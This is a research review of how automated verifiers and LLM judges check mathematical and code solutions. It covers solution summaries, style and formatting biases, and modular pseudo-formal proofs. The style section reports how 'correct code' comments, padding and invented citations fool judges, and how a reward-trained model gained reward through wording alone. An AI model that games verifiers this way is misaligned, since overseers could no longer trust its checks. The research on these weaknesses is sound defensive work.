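The error rate per step may also change with the length of the solution. *seqBench* (2025) found that a model solving problems was substantially more likely to make a mistake at an early step, such as the fifth, in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. If verifiers behave similarly when checking solutions, the figure of 0.61 could be too high.

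The number of steps depends on how the text is divided. Merging 50 small steps into 10 large ones improves the odds only if the verifier is about as accurate on each large step as on each small one. A summary is more likely to help if it removes claims the verifier would otherwise have to check.

### Verifying a summary instead of the full reasoning

The Outcome-based Process Verifier (*OPV*) puts this idea into practice by first having the language model DeepSeek-V3 condense the chain of thought into a linear solution, usually of 5 to 15 steps. DeepSeek-V3 keeps the calculations and case analyses that lead to the answer and drops failed attempts, repeated calculations and assumptions that were later withdrawn. It is instructed not to add new methods or information.

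A second model, the verifier, then reads the problem and the condensed solution. It writes an explanation and gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. It doesn't judge the steps after the first error, because they rest on a faulty premise.

The researchers trained the verifier in rounds. In each round, the current version checked every solution several times. The researchers then sent experts mainly the solutions on which its verdicts disagreed most. About a fifth of the solutions they sent were ones on which its verdicts were consistent, to catch cases where it was consistently wrong. Three experts examined each solution. The researchers kept a label only if all three found the solution correct, or if at least two located an error within two steps of each other. Experts did not count a flaw as an error if two or three sentences could easily fix it.

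An expert's label shows where an error is but not the full reasoning needed to find it. The researchers therefore had models write many verifications and trained the verifier on those that matched the experts' labels. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning. The verifier received a reward of −1 if it was wrong about whether the solution contained an error, and otherwise a positive reward that shrank the further its chosen step was from the experts' step.

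This process produced more than 40,000 expert annotations. The researchers set aside about 2,200 annotated solutions as a test set, OPV-Bench, with roughly equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. Without a reference answer, OPV's F1 score for identifying correct solutions was 83.1, compared with 76.7 for Qwen3-32B and 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview, which is much larger than OPV. Accepting every solution would score about 67. Each model's verdict was a majority vote over eight checks.

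The researchers also used OPV to choose among answers to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and OPV checked each solution 16 times. The researchers then weighted each answer's vote by how often OPV accepted the solutions that led to it. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote | Vote weighted by OPV | At least one of eight correct |
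|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.9 | 63.8 | 68.0 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 87.1 | 88.3 | 90.8 | 96.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.3 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 96.7 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reached 73.3% accuracy with 64 solutions and 64 checks of each. The abstract of *OPV* compares this with 55.2% for a single attempt, but an ordinary majority vote over the 64 solutions reached 66.6%, so OPV contributed about 7 of the 18 points. The gains for strong models are small in absolute terms. For example, gpt-oss-120b improved from 93.3% to 96.7% by solving one more problem.

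### How much of the gain comes from summarising?

OPV's score of 83.1 on OPV-Bench doesn't measure the benefit of summarising, because every verifier tested there read the same summaries. Its advantage over Qwen3-Max-Preview must come from differences between the verifiers, including OPV's training.

The clearest comparison is with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model the researchers trained to make OPV. It scored 75.5 on the same summaries, so training added 7.6 points. An early version of OPV scored 75.4, no better than the untrained model, and a later version trained on more annotations scored 79.0. OPV-Bench may exaggerate the gain somewhat. Earlier versions of the verifier had been inconsistent on most of the annotated solutions, so the benchmark may contain many cases that the untrained model found unusually hard.

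The paper and its appendices do not compare full chains of thought with summaries of them. The appendices give precision and recall for each part of OPV-Bench, so one can calculate how training changed the rates of false positives and false negatives. These rates are for solutions checked without a reference answer.

| Level of problem | False acceptance, before and after training | False rejection, before and after training |
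|---|---|---|
| School | 49% → 13% | 5% → 7% |
| High-school competition | 51% → 10% | 3% → 9% |
| Undergraduate | 57% → 18% | 11% → 28% |

Before training, the model accepted about half of the wrong solutions even though they were already in summary form, so a concise, orderly solution was not enough for it to find the errors. Training made it much stricter, but it also rejected considerably more correct solutions to undergraduate problems.

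Summarising may still have contributed indirectly. Solutions in OPV-Bench average about seven steps, and experts can check seven steps much faster than a chain of several thousand tokens. The researchers plausibly credit the summaries with making so many annotations possible, but they did not measure how long experts took with and without the summaries.

To measure the direct effect of summarising, researchers would need to give the same verifier each solution as both a full chain and a summary. They would also need to train one verifier on full chains and another on summaries, since a verifier trained on summaries would have an unfair advantage when reading them. A third version of each solution, with only the failed attempts removed, would show whether the benefit came from shortening the text or from removing rival claims.

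### When a summary leaves out too much

A summary that omits a necessary step can make a correct solution look wrong. Reasoning models usually finish with a short write-up, and the OPV paper first tried to use these write-ups as the summaries. They omitted crucial intermediate steps, and changing the prompt didn't fix the problem, so the paper used DeepSeek-V3 to summarise the full reasoning instead.

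OPV checked the models' own write-ups of about 674,000 mathematical solutions in a public training dataset and flagged 53,700. All the solutions had already passed a check of their final answers. Experts examined 50 of the flagged solutions and agreed that 44 were faulty. Two of the other six were correct solutions whose write-ups had introduced gaps in the logic. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it confirms that omissions can cause false rejections.

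A summary can cause a correct solution to fail verification by omitting a single reason. For example, a summary of the solution for the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶ might state that the first five powers of 7 end in 7, 9, 3, 1 and 7, and conclude that the pattern repeats every four powers. This is true, but without the explanation that the last digit of each power determines the next, it is only a generalisation from five examples. OPV is instructed to reject incomplete inductive reasoning, so it could reasonably fail this solution.

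The verifier can't tell from the summary alone whether the summariser cut the missing step or the original model never wrote it. Models do often leave steps out. In *seqBench*, missing steps were the main reason that solvers failed. A verifier that fills every gap charitably will therefore accept some solutions that were never complete, and one that flags every gap will punish the solver for the summariser's omissions. (A summary can also introduce a new error or silently repair an old one.)

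How much detail a summary needs depends on how well the verifier tolerates gaps. On AIME 2025, OPV improved the results even though it read the models' own brief write-ups. The researchers attribute this to the experts' rule of overlooking flaws that a few sentences could fix. A stricter verifier, like the GPT-5.5 judge that rejected valid proofs for omitting details that are conventionally left out, would probably need a fuller summary.

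The evidence supports cutting failed attempts and repeated checks before cutting any step the answer depends on. A developer can also keep the full chain of thought and have the verifier consult it when a summary seems to have a gap. This would add little work if gaps are rare, and it would show whether the original reasoning included the missing step.

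## Can formatting and style persuade a verifier that an answer is right?

Formatting and style can lead LLM judges to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. But many published figures for "style bias" instead measure which of two equally good answers a judge prefers. Style affects rule-based matchers only when it stops them from reading the final answer.

### Preferring a style and accepting a wrong answer

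A style causes a verification error only if it changes the verdict on whether an answer is correct. A judge that compares two correct answers and picks the one with headings has shown a preference for a format, but it hasn't made a mistake about correctness. If it would still reject a wrong answer with headings, its preference causes no false acceptances.

Researchers test whether a judge prefers a style by showing it two versions of the same content and counting how often it picks each one. To test whether style causes verification errors, they take answers known to be correct or wrong and change the style of each. The judge assesses the original and restyled versions separately, and the researchers compare its error rates on the two.

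Some experiments make a judge choose between a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one. A judge that picks the wrong answer has made a mistake about correctness, but its choice doesn't show whether it would have accepted that answer if shown it alone.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested verbosity by telling a model to pad answers with relevant but redundant sentences, without adding new information.

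### How strong is the preference for Markdown?

The comparison of Markdown with plain prose by Soumik, described earlier, scores each judge's preference as follows:

style bias = share of verdicts for Markdown − share of verdicts for plain prose

Each judge compared 50 pairs of answers with identical content, one in prose and one in Markdown, and could declare a tie, which is the ideal verdict. The score runs from −1 for a judge that always picks prose to +1 for one that always picks Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, which would mean choosing Markdown 88% of the time if there were no ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3-70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first answer can't explain the scores.

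Some preference for Markdown is reasonable if it makes an answer easier to read. The two human annotators chose it 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points. One of them was Soumik, though, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. So people may have a modest preference for Markdown too, but probably not one as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The preference was strongest on technical questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored +1.00 on mathematics, but on creative writing Gemini scored only +0.25 and Claude 0.00. Each score is based on only ten questions.

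A style score also depends on the text being formatted. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, put a Markdown bullet before a factual answer and asked three newer judges whether the plain or the bulleted version was more faithful. The table shows how often they chose the bulleted version.

| Judge | Answers of 1–2 words, English | Answers of 1–2 words, Turkish | Answers of 16 words or more, Turkish |
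|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 89% | 65% |

On Soumik's scale, DeepSeek would score −0.52 on the short English answers and +0.62 on the long Turkish ones. Two benchmarks could therefore show opposite biases for the same judge because one has longer answers. Ballı initially thought the judges' preferences were the same in both languages, but both sets of answers averaged only about two words.

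Length may not explain the whole change. A different model wrote the long answers, the short Turkish ones were fragments that a software fault had cut off, and the two versions appeared in only one order. The type of formatting probably also matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose a lone bullet, but it might not disfavor the headings and lists in Soumik's pairs.

Judges also differ in how they respond to length. Soumik had a model expand answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. On a scale where +1 means always choosing the longer version, Llama and the two Gemini models scored between +0.24 and +0.44, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. When the choice was between a complete answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length, all five judges, including those that favoured padding, chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

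Irrelevant cues may sway a verifier less when one answer is clearly better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) added such cues to pairs of responses and recorded which verdicts flipped. In one group of datasets, verdicts flipped most often when GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had written the two responses, and least often when one response was tested code and the other was code from open models. A wider gap in quality between the code responses could plausibly explain the lower rate, but this is only an association.

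### Style and the verdict on a single answer

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured false acceptance and false rejection separately in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They collected a correct and an incorrect program for each of 200 problems in each of five programming languages. They then made changes that didn't affect what the programs did, such as adding a comment or renaming variables, and asked six LLM judges whether each program was correct, without giving them a reference answer.

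*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) ran a similar test on answers to factual questions, adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that". Here the judges did have a reference answer. The table gives some results from both studies, and the code results are for Python programs.

| Change | Judge | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment reading "correct code" | GPT-4o | 15% → 8% | 37% → 49% |
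| Comment reading "correct code" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% → 17% | 19% → 35% |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% → 27% | 19% → 31% |
| Eight functions that the program never uses | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% → 11% | 37% → 53% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | GPT-4o | 15% → 40% | 37% → 18% |
| Uncertain phrase in a factual answer | GPT-4o | 7% → 26% | 18% → 11% |
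| Confident phrase in a factual answer | GPT-4o | 7% → 9% | 18% → 17% |

The changes in the first four rows are persuasive in the sense used earlier. The misleading comments and the uncertain phrase have the opposite effect. None of the changes reduces both kinds of error.

Adding the "correct code" comment raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge from 72% to 74% on an equal mix of correct and incorrect programs, even though it made the model accept nearly twice as many incorrect ones.

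Surprisingly, random variable names made judges more lenient, even though they make code harder for people to read. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may treat long names as a sign of sophistication. The results for unused functions are also hard to interpret. Adding one had no consistent effect, and adding eight made the programs more than five times as long, so any effect could come from either length or apparent complexity.

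Uncertain phrases did far more harm than confident ones. Llama-3-8B's false rejection rate rose from 5% to 52% when GPT-4's answers included an uncertain phrase, although GPT-4-turbo became slightly more lenient. Human graders, who also had the reference answers, were 87.3% accurate without such phrases and 87.0% accurate with them. A judge with this bias would penalise a model for admitting uncertainty about a correct answer.

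These results come from older models, and newer judges can have very different error rates. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test of twelve current models on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, though the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The test didn't vary style, so it doesn't show whether a reassuring comment would still fool them.

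More recent judges can also penalize decoration. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had judges including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score individual answers from 1 to 10. Most kinds of decoration lowered the average score. For GPT-4o, verbosity lowered it only from 9.12 to 8.78, while an incorrect or irrelevant citation lowered it to 3.94, about as much as a factual error did.

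These answers' scores had little room to rise because Gao and colleagues started with the 50 clean answers that a GPT-4o judge scored highest. Except for the versions with deliberate factual errors, the answers were meant to be correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether style helps a wrong answer pass.

Gupta and Joshi report that some judges accept responses with no real content. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model with rewards from a process reward model. Rephrasing the trained model's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward, which suggests that much of the gain came from wording rather than better reasoning.

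### Polished wrong answers against plain correct ones

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The wrong answer had LaTeX and headings, confident wording or invented citations, while the correct answer was plain or hesitant. The study used 500 pairs for each type of decoration.

Professional formatting and confident wording rarely misled these judges. With a standard prompt, they chose the wrong answer in 2.4% to 8.8% of the formatting pairs and 1.0% to 7.6% of the pairs with confident wording. Invented citations misled them much more often. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 29%. Gemma 4 chose it 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

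Yin and colleagues didn't test the same pairs without the decoration, so some of these errors may not be due to style. But the citation and confidence pairs both came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the large gap between them.

An invented citation adds a claim, so it also isn't purely a matter of style. One question was what link a discredited paper on autism had "confirmed". The wrong answer was what the paper had claimed, and the correct answer was that there was no link. A judge could prefer the wrong answer because it fits the wording of the question.

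Citations can also make a model doubt a true claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) found that citations, real or invented, made every model it tested less accurate about factual claims. The effect was strongest when an invented citation accompanied a correct claim, and a verifier that made this error would reject a correct answer.

*RM-Bench* (2024) includes the comparison that Yin and colleagues left out. The benchmark tests reward models, which score responses numerically. It presents a better and a worse response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed Markdown. "Normal" accuracy is measured on pairs in the same style, and "Hard" accuracy on pairs where the worse response has the more elaborate style. The gap between them shows how much the worse response gains from its style. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a model that relies on length or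 Markdown does well when the better response is more elaborate but poorly on Hard pairs.

Verifiers can also be biased against elaborate answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, and four chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose than when it was concise. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the rate fell from 81% to 56%.

### What reduces the effect?

**Warning the judge.** Yin and colleagues tried naming the bias in the prompt and telling the judge to ignore it. They also tried having the judge critique its own verdict for that bias and then decide again. The table shows how often each judge chose the wrong answer.

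| Wrong answer's decoration | Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.2% | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| Invented citations | gpt-oss-120b | 28.8% | 17.2% | 17.6% |
| Invented citations | Gemma 4 | 49.0% | 25.2% | 34.4% |
| LaTeX and headings | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaTeX and headings | gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
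| LaTeX and headings | Gemma 4 | 8.8% | 9.2% | 4.4% |

The warning worked best against citations but did nothing against formatting. Self-critique helped with both, but it required extra model calls. Self-critique was less effective against citations because the judge often identified a claim as false but still rated its own choice as unbiased, on the grounds that the answer addressed the question.

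The citations always accompanied the wrong answer in this test. A judge that distrusted every citation would have done perfectly, so the results don't show whether the warning would also make judges reject correct answers with citations.

Soumik found that asking models to analyze the answers step by step before giving a verdict lowered the style score from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. However, GPT-4o, which had been indifferent to padding, then preferred the longer answer, with a score of +0.26. On LLMBar, where the worse response has superficially appealing features, reasoning first raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged at 83.5%.

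For code, reasoning alone isn't enough, because the judges tested by Moon and colleagues reasoned before answering and were still misled. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was also told to write test cases first, the "correct code" comment raised false acceptances by 7 points instead of 12, but false rejections of unaltered programs rose from 20% to 36%. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found a similar trade-off. More elaborate prompts, including ones that asked for an explanation, made false rejections a severe problem, while false acceptances sometimes fell to nearly zero.

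Style can still affect a judge's verdict when the judge has a reference answer to compare against. In one experiment, uncertain phrases raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate from 7% to 26% even though it had a reference. The experiment didn't test GPT-4o without one, so it can't show how much the reference helped.

*One Bias After Another* removed the length signal from the reward models. AllenAI-Llama-8B then chose the correct answer 76% of the time when that answer was verbose, up from 56%, and did no worse when it was concise. For DeBERTa, the same change reduced accuracy on verbose correct answers from 84% to 47%, which suggests that the model had been relying on length rather than checking the mathematics.

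A developer can also strip the style from the response before the judge sees it. Deleting comments from code, for example, would undo the effect of a "correct code" comment, because the judge would receive the original program. Soumik recommends putting responses into a common format before judging, though the study didn't test this.

Stripping the formatting from an answer has to preserve its content. A badly written program could turn 7²⁰²⁶ into 72026, and deleting a comment could remove an explanation the judge needs. Stripping formatting can't remove a confident or hesitant tone, because the tone is in the wording.

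## Does restructuring an argument into separate modules help a verifier?

Dividing an argument into modules can help a verifier, but other steps matter too. The most successful method states the premises of each module, checks the modules one at a time, and then reviews any objections against the original proof. Without that review, the method did worse than an ordinary LLM judge.

Splitting an argument into separate modules lets the verifier check whether a few stated premises imply one stated conclusion, without keeping track of the whole solution. Removing headings or confident wording doesn't change the task in this way, because the verifier still has to follow the same argument.

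### One format for solving and another for checking

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, proposed that models should write differently when finding an answer than when presenting it for verification. A chain of thought helps a model find an answer because the model reasons before it commits to a claim. They argued that a verifier does better with the format of a mathematics paper, in which a theorem states the answer, lemmas support it, and each has its own proof.

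The system sampled 200 responses to each problem from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the same model checked each promising response 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the response as a theorem with lemmas, checked the main proof assuming the lemmas were true, and then checked the lemmas. When a claim looked suspicious, it tried to prove or correct the claim and worked out whether the final answer would change. The system submitted the response that passed most often, but compared the leading responses directly when their scores were close.

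This system solved eight of 15 problems from AIME 2024, while a majority vote solved four and a single attempt solved one. On one problem, only one of the 200 responses reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The correct response passed 98% of its checks, and no response with the answer 1 passed more than 36%.

Zhao and colleagues found that their system chose a correct answer more often as the number of sampled responses grew, even though the verifier had more wrong responses to reject. They looked at problems for which at least one sampled response was correct, leaving out those that a majority vote already solved. They call this effect "implicit scaling" and attribute it to differences in quality among correct responses. Some correct responses skip a difficult step or make a slip that doesn't affect the answer, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one rigorous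 enough to pass nearly every check.

They did not measure how well the responses were written, though. The verifier also rewrote every response before checking it, so differences in layout probably mattered less than differences in rigour. Implicit scaling is therefore evidence that complete arguments are easier to verify, but weaker evidence that well-organised ones are.

### Testing the theorem-and-lemma rewrite

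Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of the rewrite by removing it from the prompt. They ran 20 checks on each of 1,080 responses to 54 MATH problems and 120 responses to six AIME problems. The verifier rejected a response if the number of checks that found an error exceeded a threshold, which they set to make the rates of false rejection and false acceptance roughly equal. The paper calls a false rejection a "false positive" because it treats finding an error as the positive outcome. The table uses this report's terms.

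| Prompt | False rejection, MATH | False acceptance, MATH | False rejection, AIME | False acceptance, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, with rewrite | 14% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| Shortened prompt | 17% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| No rewrite | 16% | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Pieces checked in separate conversations | 19% | 23% | 11% | 14% |

Removing the rewrite raised every error rate, but only slightly. On MATH, the verifier misjudged between 11 and 22 more responses. Each problem supplied 20 responses, so errors on a single problem could account for the change. On AIME, the difference is five or six responses from only six problems. Shortening the prompt, which dropped details such as an instruction not to cut the output short, raised false rejections on MATH by more than removing the rewrite did. These results suggest that rewriting helps but don't establish it.

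The rewriting prompt also told the model to work out every step in full detail and to assume for the time being that the solution was correct. Some of the benefit may have come from the added detail rather than the rearrangement.

The format doesn't suit every task either. In one group of LiveBench problems, the model gets a proof with its formulas removed and must list the numbered formulas in the order they fill the gaps. The answer is a list of numbers, which is awkward to state as a theorem. This was the only group on which the system did no better than a majority vote, solving 10 of 44 problems while the vote solved 11.

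Checking the pieces in separate conversations gave the worst results. Zhao and colleagues blamed miscalibration, saying the verifier raised too many false alarms. This is surprising because a later method, the most developed one for restructuring proofs, also checks each piece separately.

### What a pseudo-formal proof contains

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that proofs in Lean are easy to check partly because every lemma states exactly what it assumes and establishes. A pseudo-formal proof has the same structure but uses ordinary mathematical language, so it can cite results and techniques that formal libraries don't yet contain.

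The proof consists of modules. Each module is a triple (P, c, π), where P is a set of premises, c is a conclusion and π is a proof of that conclusion. The solution for the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶ could become two modules:

| | Lemma | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | n is a positive integer | None |
| Conclusion | 7ⁿ⁺⁴ ends in the same digit as 7ⁿ | 7²⁰²⁶ ends in 9 |
| Proof | The last digit of one power determines the last digit of the next, and 7⁵ ends in 7, as 7¹ does | 2026 = 4 × 506 + 2, so by the lemma 7²⁰²⁶ ends in the same digit as 7² = 49 |

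A dependency graph has an arrow from one module to another when the first module's proof uses the second's conclusion, so here the theorem points to the lemma. The graph can't contain a loop, because that would make the argument circular.

A separate structure, the scope forest, records which premises a module inherits. A module can use its own premises and those of all its ancestors in the forest. For example, if a section of a proof begins "let S be a vector space", every lemma in the section can refer to S without introducing it again. Each module has at most one parent, which prevents it from inheriting conflicting definitions.

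Premises and conclusions often pass between modules in opposite directions. A lemma inside the proof of a proposition inherits premises from the proposition, while the proposition depends on the lemma's conclusion.

### How the method checks a proof

A language model first translates the original proof into modules, with instructions to preserve the argument and not to repair mistakes. An optional check compares the translation with the original.

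In the next stage, called block verification, the model checks each module in a separate call. Each call includes the module, its inherited premises, and the premises and conclusions of the modules it uses, but not their proofs. The model treats those other modules as correct and checks whether the module's proof establishes its conclusion, including whether the premises of each cited result hold.

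Some objections from these checks will be trivial, and others will be about mistakes the translation introduced. A further call to the model, the calibrator, compares the objections with the original proof and gives a verdict. The user can tell it how strict to be. For competition problems, the calibrator also regraded every step of the original solution and could report errors that the module checks missed.

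Finally, the system repeats the whole process several times and accepts a proof only if every run accepts it. This "pessimistic" rule reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

Barkallah and colleagues illustrate the method with a flawed solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early part of the solution proves that a certain set S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. The proof of a later lemma wrongly takes this to mean that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2}, for example, meets the first condition but has one positive and one negative member.

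In the original solution, a reader has to remember the exact wording of the earlier result when the solution uses it later. In the translation, the later lemma is a module, so the verifier receives the earlier conclusion alongside the proof that misuses it. The verifier compared the two and rejected the lemma without having to recheck the rest of the solution.

### What the context theorem proves

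Barkallah and colleagues also prove that the amount of text needed for each check doesn't have to grow with the length of the proof. Their theorem covers "good" pseudo-formal proofs, in which each module's premises, conclusion and proof are at most L characters long and the scope forest is at most D levels deep.

To check a module, the verifier needs the module itself, the premises of up to D ancestors, and the statements of the results that the module cites. A proof of L characters can cite at most L results, because each citation takes at least one character. Up to a constant factor, the verifier therefore needs no more than this much text:

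L × (L + D + 1)

The formula doesn't include the number of modules. A proof with 1,000 modules needs 1,000 checks, but each check has the same limit as in a proof with ten modules. A model that reads the whole proof in one call needs a context that grows with the proof.

The last part of the argument uses a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal, which implies that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can carry out the checking procedure if it writes enough intermediate steps. One transformer of fixed size can therefore check every module.

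The theorem assumes that a good pseudo-formal proof already exists and that checking a module takes time proportional to the length of the text. It doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are right, because the transformer would reproduce any mistakes in the checking procedure. The paper bases its claim that smaller contexts improve accuracy on experiments in which models do worse on longer inputs. Liu's retrieval experiments suggest that competing content can matter more than length, and separate modules may also help by removing some of that content.

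The formula is also a very loose limit. With L = 1,000 and D = 3, it allows about a million characters per check. In the competition experiments, a module check used about 1,700 tokens of input, including instructions, compared with 2,600 for a judge that read the whole solution. That small a difference probably explains little of the method's advantage there. Input length could matter more for research papers, where the judge's input averaged 24,000 tokens.

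### Results on competition and research proofs

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with an LLM judge that used the same model and read the original proof. They used three benchmarks, two of which they built themselves.

| Benchmark | What the verifier checks | Labels | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 AI-written solutions to 80 competition problems | 1,860 steps, each marked correct or wrong | GPT-5.4 mini |
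| ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 research papers | 109 errors that authors later corrected | GPT-5.4 mini |
| FirstProofGradingBench | 16 AI-written proofs for research problems | 24 errors that expert referees found | GPT-5.5 |

In these experiments, recall is the share of known errors that the verifier finds, and precision is the share of its objections that match a known error.

On Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps when each ran eight times. Pseudo-formalization raised 28% fewer false flags per proof, so it had better precision at a given level of recall.

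The advantage is less clear when the verifier only has to accept or reject a whole proof. Pseudo-formalization caught substantially more of the flawed proofs, but the proofs it rejected were not consistently more likely to be flawed than those the judge rejected. Reducing false flags doesn't necessarily reduce false rejections, because the verdicts stay the same if the flags disappear only from proofs that also contain a real error.

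The verifiers read each research paper as it was before its authors corrected it. No matter how many times both methods ran, pseudo-formalization found more of the known errors than the judge and raised fewer other objections. Even with eight runs, each method missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

The labels for these papers are incomplete because authors report only the mistakes they know about, so some objections counted as false alarms may be right. The labels are also coarse, since an objection counted as a match if it was anywhere in the faulty theorem or its proof, even if it gave the wrong reason. When the researchers required the verifier to name the labelled result itself, pseudo-formalization's advantage grew. The benchmark's size is also reported inconsistently. The main text and cost figures refer to 100 papers, but the appendix on how the researchers selected them ends with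 35.

A separate comparison on 35 papers found an advantage with all three sizes of GPT-5.4, so the benefit isn't specific to one small model.

FirstProofGradingBench has better labels but far fewer proofs. It comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and referee AI systems' attempts to solve them. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and three correct. An objection counted as a match only if it identified the same defect as a referee, not just the same passage.

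With one run, pseudo-formalization had a recall of 0.66 and the judge 0.54, at almost equal precision (0.77 and 0.76). More runs raised pseudo-formalization's recall to 0.71 and barely changed the judge's. The difference after one run is only about three errors out of 24. GPT-5.5 decided which objections matched, and the researchers disagreed with two of the eight pseudo-formalization matches they reviewed. This benchmark is therefore weak evidence on its own, and its three correct proofs are too few to measure false rejections.

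Pseudo-formalization is also expensive. One run costs about nine times as much as a run of the judge on Hard2Verify, and ten times as much on the research papers. Checking all 200 Hard2Verify solutions cost about $33 with one run of pseudo-formalization and $30 with eight runs of the judge. Running the judge repeatedly finds more errors but also adds false alarms, and in these experiments it never reached the precision of pseudo-formalization at the same recall.

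### Which parts of the method matter?

To find out where the improvement came from, Barkallah and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested what remained on Hard2Verify.

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| A single call reads the original and the translation, with no separate module checks | Better than the judge, but worse than the full method |
| Separate module checks, but the calibrator accepts every objection | Worse than the judge |
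| One call per original step, with the whole solution visible | Fewer false flags than the judge, but many more missed errors |
| One call per original step, with only the problem and that step visible | Worse than with the whole solution visible |

The variant with a single call is the most direct test of presentation. It makes no separate checks but still does better than a judge that reads only the original argument, which suggests that the modular version is easier to check. However, the model also receives the argument twice and benefits from the computation that went into the translation, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of presentation.

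Making many small checks doesn't explain the method's success. Solutions averaged 9.3 original steps and 9.9 modules, so checking each step took nearly as many calls as checking each module. Even with the whole solution visible, the step-by-step variant needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as the judge found in one call.

Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake. This put isolated steps at a disadvantage, because a verifier given only one step can't detect mistakes in earlier ones.

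### Why separate checks hurt in one study and helped in another

Checking pieces separately made verification worse in the 2025 study but better in the 2026 study. The best explanation is that separate checks help only when something reviews their objections. Without the calibrator's judgment, the 2026 method also did worse than an ordinary judge.

False alarms add up across modules, as they do across the steps of a long solution. A calibrator that reads the original can dismiss many of them before they cause a correct proof to be rejected.

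The verifier being too strict overall can't fully explain Zhao and colleagues' result. They appear to have set the rejection threshold separately for each prompt, which would have compensated for general strictness. The remaining harm probably came from some solutions drawing more false alarms than others, for example because they had more pieces.

The name "calibration" may also be too narrow. On Hard2Verify, the calibrator dismissed false objections, regraded every step and looked for missed errors. The experiment removed all three functions together, so it can't show which one mattered most.

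Explicit premises are another possible explanation, but they were not enough on their own in two cases. The prompt that Zhao and colleagues used already asked for self-contained lemmas with their assumptions included, and the variant without the calibrator's judgment also had explicit premises.

Identifying the premises of each step helps models find errors in mathematical reasoning. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) added premises without rewriting the steps. A model first lists each step's premises, which are the earlier steps that the step directly relies on. The model then checks the step's logic against those premises instead of everything that came before, and checks its calculations in isolation. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks any otherwise sound step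 that depends on a faulty one.

The table shows the share of steps that models labelled correctly in solutions to MATH problems, first with all the earlier steps visible and then with only the premises.

| Model | Steps in correct solutions | Steps in wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% → 51% | 47% → 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% → 78% | 56% → 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% → 91% | 53% → 70% |
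| GPT-4o | 99% → 92% | 51% → 70% |

Every model did better on wrong solutions and worse on correct ones, and for Llama 3.1 8B the loss outweighed the gain. Even GPT-4o's change would matter to a verifier that rejects a solution over a single flagged step. If errors were independent, the chance of passing a correct ten-step solution would fall from about 87% to 43%. Explicit premises therefore make some kind of review more important.

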